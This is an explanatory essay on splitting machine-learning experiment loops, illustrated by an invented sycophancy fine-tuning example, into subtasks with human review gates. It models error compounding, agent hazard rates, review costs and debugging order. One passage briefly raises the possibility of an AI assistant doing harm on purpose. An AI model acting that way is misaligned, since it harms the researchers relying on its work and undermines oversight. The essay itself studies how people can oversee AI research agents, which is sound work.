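# Can debugging and iterating on machine-learning experiments be split into short, human-checked subtasks?

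## What an ML experiment involves and what splitting it would mean

Machine learning is largely experimental because researchers can seldom predict whether a change to a model's data, design or training method will help. They form a hypothesis, implement the change, train the model, measure and diagnose the results, and decide what to try next. This cycle is called the experiment loop, and until recently people carried out all of it by hand.

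AI agents now do much of that work. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly using tools such as a code editor and a job scheduler. A researcher can split the loop into subtasks, each with a stated input and output, and place a gate after each, where work stops until a person approves it, changes it or ends it. Or the researcher can set a goal, leave the agent to run its own experiments for several days, and read the results afterwards. Laboratories do both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave each agent a deliberately vague starting point and left it to propose ideas, run experiments and work out what to try next.

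### One turn of the loop

Suppose a researcher wants to make a small language model less sycophantic, meaning less prone to telling users what they want to hear. For example, the model might answer a factual question correctly, then give a wrong answer once the user has voiced a wrong belief. The researcher decides to fine-tune the model, or continue its training on a modest set of new examples. This case is invented, but its scale comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents reduce sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They allowed each attempt roughly 30 minutes of training on one H200 graphics processor.

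The hypothesis is that the model can already answer correctly and will keep doing so under pressure if it is trained on its own unpressured replies. (In the real study, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.) So the researcher writes code that asks the model each question without a user's opinion and stores the answer, then adds a user's mistaken opinion to the same question and trains the model to give the stored answer anyway. The run finishes without an error. An evaluation script then puts 200 new questions to the fine-tuned model and to the model before fine-tuning, which serves as the baseline for measuring the change. The baseline keeps to the correct answer on 52% of the questions, and the fine-tuned model does so on 53%.

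The table lists what each stage produces. The training time comes from Chen and colleagues. The other times are illustrative and assume someone who already knows the code.

| Stage | What it produces | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | A hypothesis: the change, and the score it should move | An hour or so, after the reading |
| Implement | A code change and a training set | Half a day to two days |
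| Train | A run: new model weights, and logs of errors, warnings and settings | 30 minutes |
| Evaluate | Metrics: test scores for the new model and the baseline | Minutes |
| Diagnose | An explanation of the metrics | An hour to several days |
| Decide | The next run, or a reason to stop | Minutes to an hour |

A small change in score may be due to chance. On 200 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way, from the choice of questions alone. The score also depends on the seed, the number that fixes a run's randomness, such as the order of the training examples. Repeating a run with other seeds shows how much the result varies by luck; Chen and colleagues used three seeds when they tested ideas from human researchers. A one-point rise on one seed is too small to count as a gain, though the real improvement could be three or four points.

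The way the researcher adds up the scores matters too. Chen and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

In the example, that fraction is (53 − 52) / (100 − 52), or about 2%. Their agents worked on three sycophancy tests at once and saw the geometric mean of the three fractions, which is zero if the score on any test is at or below the baseline. A researcher using the same formula could make real progress on two tests and still see a result of zero.

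The experimenter also has to choose which tests to use. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three, which measure whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, whether it mirrors the user's opinions on politics or philosophy, and whether it protects the user's self-image. A fix for one of these behaviors may not change the scores for the others. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), one variant of a fix performed better on several tests in a nine-billion-parameter model and worse in a two-billion-parameter one. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) scores only fixed-format answers, before and after training, so it doesn't show how the training affects free conversation.

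An unchanged score could mean that the idea is wrong, the code has a bug, the model needs more training, or the test is too insensitive to detect a difference. The researcher has to find out which before it makes sense to start the next run.

All of this takes longer with larger models. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop at Meta, where one iteration on one advertising model takes a senior engineer days to weeks. Training runs on shared computers get interrupted, data pipelines fail, and the baseline drifts as colleagues update the reference model. The balance of effort seems fairly constant, though. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight researchers, whose accounts suggested that they come up with hypotheses quickly and that even senior people spend most of their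 time coding and debugging.

### What a useful piece looks like

Splitting a project into subtasks is useful only if a worker can finish each subtask without doing the rest, a person can tell whether it was done well, and checking it takes less effort than doing it. The stages of the sycophancy experiment differ a good deal in how well they meet these conditions.

Launching and monitoring the training run meets all three conditions and is the easiest part of the experiment to delegate, though there is also the least need to delegate it. The worker needs only a script and a machine, and a quick look at the log shows whether the run finished.

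A hypothesis takes a minute to read, and a worker can write one without touching the code, but judging whether it is good is much harder. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had published on at least one of the seven problems in the study. For three of the problems, no idea both improved the safety score and preserved the model's general abilities. The researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results, and people find out which hypotheses are good by repeatedly testing and revising them.

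The main difficulty with code is the time it takes to check. A worker with a clear specification can write the training script alone, and a competent reader can in principle verify it. But the dangerous faults let the program run and produce plausible numbers. One of Owen's interviewees described getting mathematically wrong results with no explicit bug, and called that very hard to debug. To rule out such a fault in the sycophancy script, a reviewer may have to trace the data through every step, which can take as long as writing the script.

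Diagnosis does not fit into a short subtask, because a worker explaining why a score stayed flat needs the hypothesis, the code, the logs and the test questions, and probably the freedom to run more experiments.

Whether the cost condition is met also depends on whether the human check is compared with human or agent labour. Chen and colleagues estimated that their agents cost about $4 an hour in model usage, and they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for up to 48 hours produced roughly 150 scored methods per problem, so each method took at most about 1.6 agent-hours, or $6.40, excluding GPU costs. A ten-minute human check costs $25. That is cheap compared with having the researcher write the code, but it is about four times the cost of the agent's work, so the check is worthwhile only if it catches enough errors to justify the expense.

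### Dividing the work, judging the pieces, waiting at the gates

Discussions of this subject often run three questions together, and a yes to one is easily taken for a yes to all.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Each category has its own inputs and outputs. "Run", for example, can take in a benchmark with its supporting software and produce a set of results. Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement. It split a task when two parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. That rule is sensible for forecasting, but it leaves open whether a worker can do one part without knowing what happened in the others.

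Each piece of an experiment can pass review on its own and the whole experiment can still fail. In the sycophancy example, the hypothesis may be reasonable, the code may do exactly what the hypothesis requires, the run may finish, and the script may score every answer correctly. But if the training targets factual errors under pressure while the test measures agreement with political opinions, the result is worthless, even though no reviewer who checked only one piece made a mistake. One of Owen's interviewees raised a similar problem about agents. If an agent reports that a new architecture failed, a reader cannot tell from the report alone whether the architecture does not work or the agent made a mistake while building it.

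Whether splitting an experiment is worthwhile also depends on how long each human check delays the work that follows. If a half-hour run ends at seven in the evening and the reviewer returns at nine the next morning, the next step waits fourteen hours. Reviewing 150 methods for ten minutes each would take 25 hours of a two-day search. Chen and colleagues instead had another AI model read the code and approve or reject each method before training. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, lists the time experiments take among the likely bottlenecks. When a run takes several days, though, an hour's wait for review adds little and may save the whole run.

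### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed that the field aim for a "minimal viable product" before a full solution. This would be an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research itself, and it would not have to be smarter than the best human experts. Leike argued that alignment had more ideas than people to pursue them, and that judging an idea is often easier than having one. The main drawback, which Leike acknowledged, is that day-to-day empirical alignment work looks much like other machine-learning work, so a system that speeds up one may speed up the other at least as much.

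Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, adopts the idea but defines it more demandingly, as AI labour that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith divides the field by how people can check the results. In empirical alignment research, experiments can provide evidence against bad ideas. In conceptual research, such as working out what threats a future system might pose or how to build an overall safety argument, people have to judge the work by thinking and arguing about it, without an experiment to test it first. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating empirical research and expects that to help with the rest.

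In the sycophancy experiment, lowering the measured rate of sycophancy is at the easy end of this scale, because it is what Carlsmith calls a "number go up" task. Deciding whether the test captures the behaviour is ordinary science and needs more judgement. Deciding whether a fix in a two-billion-parameter model provides much evidence about the safety of a far stronger one is at least partly conceptual. The question of splitting the loop mainly concerns the first two tasks.

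If the loop splits well, alignment researchers may need only short-lived assistants under close direction, and there is a good case that such assistants are enough. Most of the hours go into engineering, which is what agents do best. Their ability is usually measured by the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% probability. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The evaluation organisation METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then the horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months,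 according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information. A 50% chance of success is too low to justify leaving an agent alone with a week's work, but the agent should easily manage a subtask of an hour or two.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond thirty minutes. If the pieces of one job behave like separate tasks, which they may not, splitting five hours of work into half-hour pieces would make each piece much easier than the whole, and splitting it further would help little.

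Close direction also keeps people involved in the work that models do worst. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An assistant that writes one function and stops also has less opportunity to do harm, either by accident or on purpose, which is the case that worries Carlsmith most.

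The case for agents that work alone for days rests on the parts of the loop that are hardest to split. Someone who has watched the last twenty runs knows things about the next one that no brief contains, and a fresh assistant at each stage would lack that knowledge. Waiting for people between stages also adds up. Gao and colleagues found that their agent brought a larger gain than engineers using scripts to automate single steps, and they credit most of its advantage to moving from phase to phase without an engineer passing the work along. Carlsmith thinks that if companies automate the research that makes AI more capable while safety work waits on slow and scarce humans, the humans will probably run out of time. On this view, requiring a human check at every stage could reduce safety overall, at least for problems where an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works, as Chen and colleagues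 say of theirs.

Carlsmith also describes an arrangement between the two, where agents keep working while people evaluate the output as it arrives and step in only when they see a problem. That removes the wait, but it depends on someone noticing an error before the agents have done a week of further runs that rely on it.

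## How errors add up over many steps, and what a check changes

Suppose the sycophancy experiment takes twenty steps, among them writing the prompt template, storing the unpressured answers, pairing them with wrong opinions and setting the learning rate. A worker gets each step right 95% of the time. If any mistake ruins the result, and the chance of one is the same at every step whatever happened earlier, the whole experiment comes out right with probability

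pⁿ = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

where p is the chance of getting one step right and n is the number of steps.

### Adding a reviewer

Now put a gate after every step. The reviewer catches a fraction c of the wrong steps and has the worker redo each one until an attempt passes. Correct steps always pass. An attempt is then right with probability p, or wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), or else it goes back for another try. The chance that an accepted step is right is therefore

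p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

A reviewer who catches 80% of errors raises the reliability of each accepted step from 95% to 0.95/0.96, or just under 99%. All twenty steps are then right 81% of the time. If the reviewer catches 20% of errors, each accepted step is right 96% of the time and the experiment succeeds 44% of the time. Catching 80% of the errors leaves a fifth of them, so twenty reviewed steps are about as risky as four unreviewed ones. With the weaker reviewer, they are about as risky as sixteen.

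Redoing work adds little time, because the reviewer sends back only one attempt in 25. Reviewing takes more time, which is a reason to use fewer gates. In the table, the reviewer still catches 80% of faults, and the worker redoes everything since the last gate whenever the reviewer finds one.

| Where the gates are | Chance of a correct result | Steps worked | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36% | 20 | 0 |
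| After every step | 81% | 21 | 21 |
| After every five steps | 80% | 24 | 5 |
| Only at the end | 74% | 41 | 2 |

A human check after every five steps works almost as well as a check after every step and requires a fifth as many reviews. This assumes that the reviewer is as good at finding a fault in five steps as in one, which is doubtful because there is five times as much to read.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer rejects one correct step in ten, the chance of success falls only from 81% to 79%, but the worker redoes about three steps instead of one. A reviewer who rejects good and bad work equally often does not raise the chance of success.

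A more serious problem is that a second attempt may repeat the first one's mistake. If the worker has misunderstood the task, every retry will contain the same error, and a reviewer with an 80% chance of spotting it each time will miss it at least once in three looks about half the time. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the original fault in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Returning the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough to fix 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

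### How far real agents fit the formula

The formula assumes that every error is fatal, but agents recover from some. If a training script crashes, the agent reads the error message and fixes the script. So p should be the chance that a step leaves no lasting fault. In experiments, lasting faults are mostly silent failures, which produce plausible but wrong numbers.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs done through web APIs, either as single subtasks or in chains of up to twenty. The models passed 93% of single subtasks. They passed 74% of the twenty-subtask chains that at least one model passed, and 61% of all twenty-subtask chains. The pass rate on long chains was 33 percentage points higher than the formula predicts by multiplying the pass rates for the separate subtasks.

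Some of that gap probably comes from the grading, which checks only the final answer, the final state and the earlier results that later ones depend on. Successful runs typically made 14 calls, fewer than one per nominal subtask, so a chain of twenty often involved less work than its length suggested. The result is good evidence against multiplying benchmark scores together, but weaker evidence that agents repair their own mistakes.

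In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents seldom repaired faults. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom appeared after a further two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. All of these runs failed, so they can't show how often agents recover. The tasks were mostly question answering rather than machine learning, and the annotator was a language model. But the timing matters for where to put gates, because a reviewer who looked a quarter of the way through would have arrived after at least half the faults had entered, with most of the work still to come.

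### From steps to hours

Real work seldom divides into equal steps, so it is often easier to count errors per hour. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of work, given that none has happened so far. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant, with time measured by how long a human would need for the task. The success rate then falls like the activity of a radioactive sample:

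success(t) = 0.5^(t / T50)

Here T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. A task can be at most about a third as long as the 50% horizon for 80% reliability, a seventh for 90%, and a seventieth for 99%. An agent with a 40-hour horizon, about what METR reported for the best models in November 2026, would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 35 minutes.

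In this model, splitting a task does not change the total risk. One 60-minute job carries the same risk as six 10-minute jobs in a row, so any benefit from splitting has to come from the checks.

Ord offered the model as a rough fit to METR's early data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore about a quarter of the 50% horizon, while the model predicts a third. The model fits human results less well. Humans succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, from which the model predicts a 6% success rate at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

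In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as the task goes on:

success(t) = 0.5^((t / T50)^k)

If k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls with time, so an agent that has got through the first hours is less likely to fail in each later hour. If k is above 1, the hazard rises. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and noted that the agents' k had barely changed as models improved.

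The table applies the three values to a worker whose 50% horizon is 40 hours.

| k | 4-hour task | 40-hour task | 160-hour task | Longest task at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 50% | 6% | 35 minutes |
| 0.6 | 84% | 50% | 20% | 2 minutes |
| 0.37 | 74% | 50% | 31% | 1.5 seconds |

A lower k means a higher predicted success rate on very long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. The last column can't be taken literally, because it would mean that a person who can finish a week-long project half the time can't reliably do two seconds of work. The curves are based on tasks in the middle of the range, and their ends are extrapolated.

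METR's S-shaped curve, the log-logistic, fits about as well as the Weibull. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the log-logistic. In March 2026, METR tested several curves by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic curve did similarly well.

More precise curve-fitting won't settle the question with the tasks METR had then. There were about 230, none longer than 30 hours, and the human times were noisy, with about 80% of individual timings falling within a factor of three of the best estimate of a task's true length. The fits are also sensitive to failures on short tasks. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. This happened because failures on trivial tasks flatten the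 whole curve, so removing them makes it steeper. The same failures would tend to lower a fitted k, even if they had nothing to do with how risk changes during a long job.

### Does a fresh start make splitting worse?

If the hazard does fall as a worker gets further into a task, that seems to count against splitting, because each new worker starts at the risky beginning and nobody reaches the safer later hours.

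If an agent completes a 40-hour task half the time, with k = 0.6, a fresh agent completes a four-hour piece of it with probability 0.5^(0.1^0.6), or 84%. Splitting the whole task into ten such pieces, each given to a fresh agent without checks, therefore lowers the success rate from 50% to 18%. In general, splitting such a task into m pieces without checks changes its success rate from 0.5 to 0.5^(m^(1 − k)).

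Now suppose someone checks each piece perfectly and has an agent redo the failures. A piece takes 1/0.84, or 1.19, attempts on average, so the whole job takes about 48 hours of agent work. Checking only the finished product and retrying the whole task takes two attempts on average, or 80 hours. Once there are good checks, the value of k hardly matters:

| k | All ten pieces succeed, no checks | Agent hours with a perfect check on each piece |
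|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 18% | 48 |
| 1 | 50% | 43 |
| 1.5 | 80% | 41 |

The same agent can also continue with its memory intact after a person approves each piece. If its hazard keeps falling as before, and it can retry a failed piece without losing its earlier progress, the job takes about 43 hours even at k = 0.6.

The objection is stronger when the checks are imperfect. With fresh agents, k = 0.6 and a reviewer who catches 80% of faulty pieces, all ten pieces are correct 69% of the time. If the same reviewer instead checks only the finished 40-hour product and catches 80% of failures there, the accepted result is correct 83% of the time. Splitting still takes less labour, 46 hours instead of 67, but it leaves more errors in the result because ten fresh starts produce more faults for the reviewer to miss. To match the single final check, the reviewer would have to catch about 90% of the faults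 in each piece.

That might be realistic, since four hours of work is easier to read than forty. But some faults, such as a mismatch between the training data and the test, appear only when the pieces are combined, so it makes sense to check both each piece and the final result. If each check catches 80% of errors, the accepted result is right 92% of the time and takes about 61 hours, which is more often right and faster than with the final check alone.

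### One agent, or a mix of easy and hard tasks

All of this assumes that k = 0.6 describes how an agent's risk changes during a single task, but that value may only reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks.

Suppose half of a set of tasks are easy and half are hard. An agent has a constant 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a constant 30% chance for each hour of a hard one. It succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks and (0.81 + 0.09)/2, or 45%, of two-hour tasks. From those averages alone, the agent would appear to get through the first hour 60% of the time and, when it does, the second hour 75% of the time (0.45/0.60). The hazard, or chance of failing in the next hour, appears to fall because most of the runs still going after an hour are on easy tasks.

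Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out that a Weibull fit of 0.6 implies only that k within a task is at least 0.6, so it could be 1 or 2. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than the figure that changed Ord's mind.

Running an agent twice on the same task can help show whether tasks differ in difficulty, because a mix of easy and hard tasks makes the two results agree more often than they would by chance. Zhao used this to reanalyse METR's data and found no sign that the hazard falls within a task. Zhao found some evidence that it rises for all five of the strongest models in METR's older dataset and for three of five in the newer one, when comparing runs launched at different times. The evidence in the newer dataset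 disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human completion times.

Zhao also assumed that the first hours of a long task are as hard as a short task of the same kind, and tested this separately. Two small open models worked through chains of simple sums in which each answer fed into the next. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to step 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which included numbers for steps the model hadn't yet reached. The effect was larger in the second model, which was tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps.

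When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short chain. This is the closest thing here to a direct test of splitting, and the result favours splitting. But the test used small models doing arithmetic, not agents doing research, and the method works only if someone can supply a correct intermediate value. In an experiment, often no one has that value until the diagnosis is finished.

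The 18% in the worked example is pessimistic. If each task has a constant hazard and tasks differ only in difficulty, all ten unchecked pieces succeed as often as the whole task does, 50% of the time. If being part of a longer task makes early steps harder, splitting helps even without checks.

A mix of tasks also makes retrying less useful than the formulas suggest. In METR's data, according to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites, a model's repeated runs on one task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that has failed a task once will often fail it again. The average of 80 hours for retrying a whole 40-hour task is therefore too low for the hard tasks, some of which may never succeed. Short pieces have the further advantage, not shown in the averages, that someone can realise sooner that the agent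 needs help. Two failures take eight hours on a four-hour piece, compared with eighty on the whole task.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The hazard can also rise because a worker's earlier mistakes cause later ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

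If step accuracy were constant and no error could be undone, the number of steps a model could complete with probability s would be

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 14 steps without an error. At 99% accuracy the number of steps rises to about 69, and at 99.9% to about 693. Because a small gain in accuracy at this level makes much longer tasks possible, Sinha and colleagues think short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

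The models did worse than a constant error rate would suggest. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error when it answered without working through the sum first. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall isn't just earlier mistakes carried forward.

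To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, evidently because of the conversation's length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters almost completely avoided this drop. But all the models, including the largest, did worse as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its context, and after a run of wrong answers another wrong answer is more likely.

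The result changed when the Qwen3 models used reasoning, writing out intermediate working before they answered. They were then equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to aim for the correct answer rather than a likely one, or because each turn began without the working from previous turns. Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are from 2025, and current agents are much stronger.

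Reasoning does not guarantee that a model will be reliable on long tasks. Zhao's models did worse on the early steps of longer chains even with reasoning turned on. In a looser check on realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% involved something like self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating a failed search in slightly different words.

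The attempts to fix the problem are the most useful part for splitting. Asking models to recheck their own totals gave mixed results, because the checking used up the context and introduced new arithmetic mistakes. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better. A new worker given a correct summary of the work so far has the same advantage, because it has no past errors to imitate. But the running-sum task is unusually well suited to this approach, because the current total is all anyone needs to know. Someone debugging a training run may need to know exactly what went wrong.

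### What the checks cost

A simple cost model shows when checking is worthwhile. Suppose an agent makes 80 model calls for each hour that a human would need for the work, at 22 cents a call. That comes to $17.60 an hour. A reviewer earning $150 an hour takes a fifth as long to check the work as a human would take to do it, which adds $30. The total cost of one success is then

(computing cost per hour + review share × human wage) × task length × average attempts

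Human review makes up 63% of the cost at these prices. It costs more than computing whenever it takes more than about 12% of the time needed to do the work. The prices are illustrative, except for the wage, which is what Chen and colleagues paid. Their agents were much cheaper to run, so at their prices human time would be most of the cost even if review were very quick.

For the 40-hour task with a 50% success rate, checking only the finished product brings the total cost to about $3,800, made up of $1,400 for computing and $2,400 for review. Having a human do the task would cost $6,000. If k = 0.6, splitting the task into ten pieces and checking each one lowers the total to about $2,270, because the agents redo less work and the reviewer rereads less of it.

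Cheaper computing can only help up to a point, because a person still has to review each attempt. If a review takes a fifth as long as doing the work, and fewer than one in five of the agent's attempts succeed, then reviewing attempts until one succeeds takes longer on average than having a person do the work. Automated tests, where they exist, can avoid this limit because rerunning them costs almost nothing.

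The model assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, that a failed attempt is worthless and that review time is proportional to the length of the work. The second assumption understates the value of agents' work, because a person can often rescue an attempt that is mostly right. The third makes splitting look better than it is, because a reviewer who returns to a project after a day on something else needs time to remember what the last piece established, however short the next one is. Ten pieces need about twelve reviews, counting retries, compared with two for the undivided task. At these prices, splitting the task costs more than it saves if the reviewer needs more than about an hour to get back into the project each time.

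## Why one debugging step depends on the result of the last

The calculations so far assume that an experiment's pieces can be listed before it starts. Debugging is harder to plan because a researcher often chooses the next test based on the result of the last one. In the sycophancy experiment, the score rose only from the baseline's 52% to 53%, and the researcher now has to find out why it rose so little.

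### Diagnosing the flat score

A chat template is the fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's, and the training loss measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. The researcher might start with five possible causes.

| Possible cause | What went wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong chat template | Training and evaluation mark the turns differently | Score the test questions in the training format |
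| Masked labels | The code should ignore the user's words and train on the answers, but ignores the answers | Print the words that count towards the loss |
| Learning rate too low | Each update changes the model too little | See whether the loss fell; retrain at a higher rate |
| Contaminated evaluation | Some test questions were also in the training set, so gains on those hide losses on the rest | Remove the overlap and score again |
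| Effect too small to see | The method works, but only slightly | Use more questions and more seeds |

A good first test is to ask the fine-tuned model the training questions again, in the training format and with the users' mistaken opinions included. If it gives the stored answers, training worked, and the problem is in the evaluation or in how well the training generalizes to new questions. If it gives the stored answer only 53% of the time, say, training failed, probably because of the labels or the learning rate.

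So the researcher reads the log and sees that the loss fell by three-quarters. It would have stayed nearly flat if the learning rate had been too low. A masking fault could still explain the drop, if the model had learned to predict the users' opinions instead of the answers. The researcher prints the words that counted towards the loss and finds only the answers.

According to the log, the model learned the stored answers, yet it doesn't give them. The researcher therefore checks which model the script has been testing and finds that the script loaded the original weights every time, a fault that was not among the five. The one-point difference came from randomness in how the model generates its answers.

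With the right weights loaded, the model gives the stored answer to 94% of the training questions and the correct answer to 60% of the test questions. It may have memorised its training set, or the templates may differ after all. It answers 75% of the test questions correctly when they are in the training format, so the template is at least part of the problem.

If the researcher had compared the two templates at the start, the script would have scored the original model both times. The scores would have differed little, and the researcher would have wrongly ruled out the template. The test itself was sound, but its result would have been misleading until the other fault was fixed.

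### When the order matters

Some of those tests could have run at the same time. Reading the log, printing the labels and searching for overlapping questions take a few minutes each, and none needs the others' results. In some searches, choosing each test based on the previous result has no benefit at all.

Suppose an experiment worked last week, and exactly one of the 16 code changes since then broke it. The researcher can switch each change on or off separately, and every test gives a clear answer. The researcher can test eight of the changes, then four from whichever half contains the fault, then two, then one, which takes four tests in sequence.

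The researcher can also choose all four tests in advance. She numbers the changes from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary, so that change 13 is 1101. Each test covers one binary digit and switches on the eight changes that have a 1 in that place. If change 13 is at fault, the first, second and fourth tests fail and the third passes, giving 1101. These four tests identify the fault as reliably as the sequence does. If each test takes 2.5 hours, all four finish in 2.5 hours on four machines, while the sequence takes ten hours.

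The fixed tests depend heavily on the assumption that exactly one change is at fault and does damage by itself, though. If changes 1 and 2 are both faulty, the results point to change 3, which is harmless. If 1 and 2 do damage only in combination, all four tests pass because none includes both, and the results point to change 0. If the real cause is something else, such as a colleague's update to the test data or a failing machine whose effects look like unstable training, all four tests fail and the results point to change 15.

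A fifth test, with only the suspected change switched on, would reveal the mistake in the first two cases, because the experiment would work. In the third case, the researcher would have to switch the suspected change off and see that the experiment still fails. Either way, the researcher can't choose the confirming test until the first four have finished. A larger fixed set of tests could allow for two faults, but someone would have to know to plan for two, and the set would need at least seven tests, since there are 120 possible pairs and six tests have only 64 possible outcomes.

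Noise is another reason to make some runs depend on earlier results. If each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, four tests are all correct only 66% of the time, whether the researcher runs them together or in turn. Running each test three times and taking the majority raises this to 89% but takes twelve runs. The researcher can get the same reliability with 8.7 runs on average by running each test twice and adding a third run only where the first two disagree. With enough machines, this still takes only two rounds.

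Debugging has to proceed one step at a time mainly when a result changes the researcher's idea of what could be wrong. When the researcher is looking for a single fault in a known list of possibilities, the checks can run at the same time.

### How many runs a clear answer takes

The 10% error rate is optimistic for many machine-learning experiments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference between them had a p-value of 0.0016. There are 126 ways to split the runs, so this one may not be typical, but a researcher comparing old code with new could easily get an unlucky set of seeds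 without knowing it. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the deep reinforcement-learning papers in Henderson and colleagues' review used five seeds or fewer.

A power calculation gives a rough idea of how many seeds a comparison needs. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two versions of a training script, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of seeds for each version is about

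n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the score between seeds and δ is the true difference. If scores typically vary by three points between seeds, detecting a three-point improvement takes about 16 seeds per version. For the sycophancy experiment that means 32 half-hour runs, or 16 GPU-hours. Detecting a one-point improvement takes about 141 seeds per version and 141 GPU-hours. With three seeds per version, the difference would have to be at least seven points, and really somewhat more, because the formula is too optimistic for small samples.

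Running more seeds doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing on a limited sample of questions. If two models disagree on a tenth of the questions, detecting a three-point difference between them takes about 870 questions, and the evaluation has only 200.

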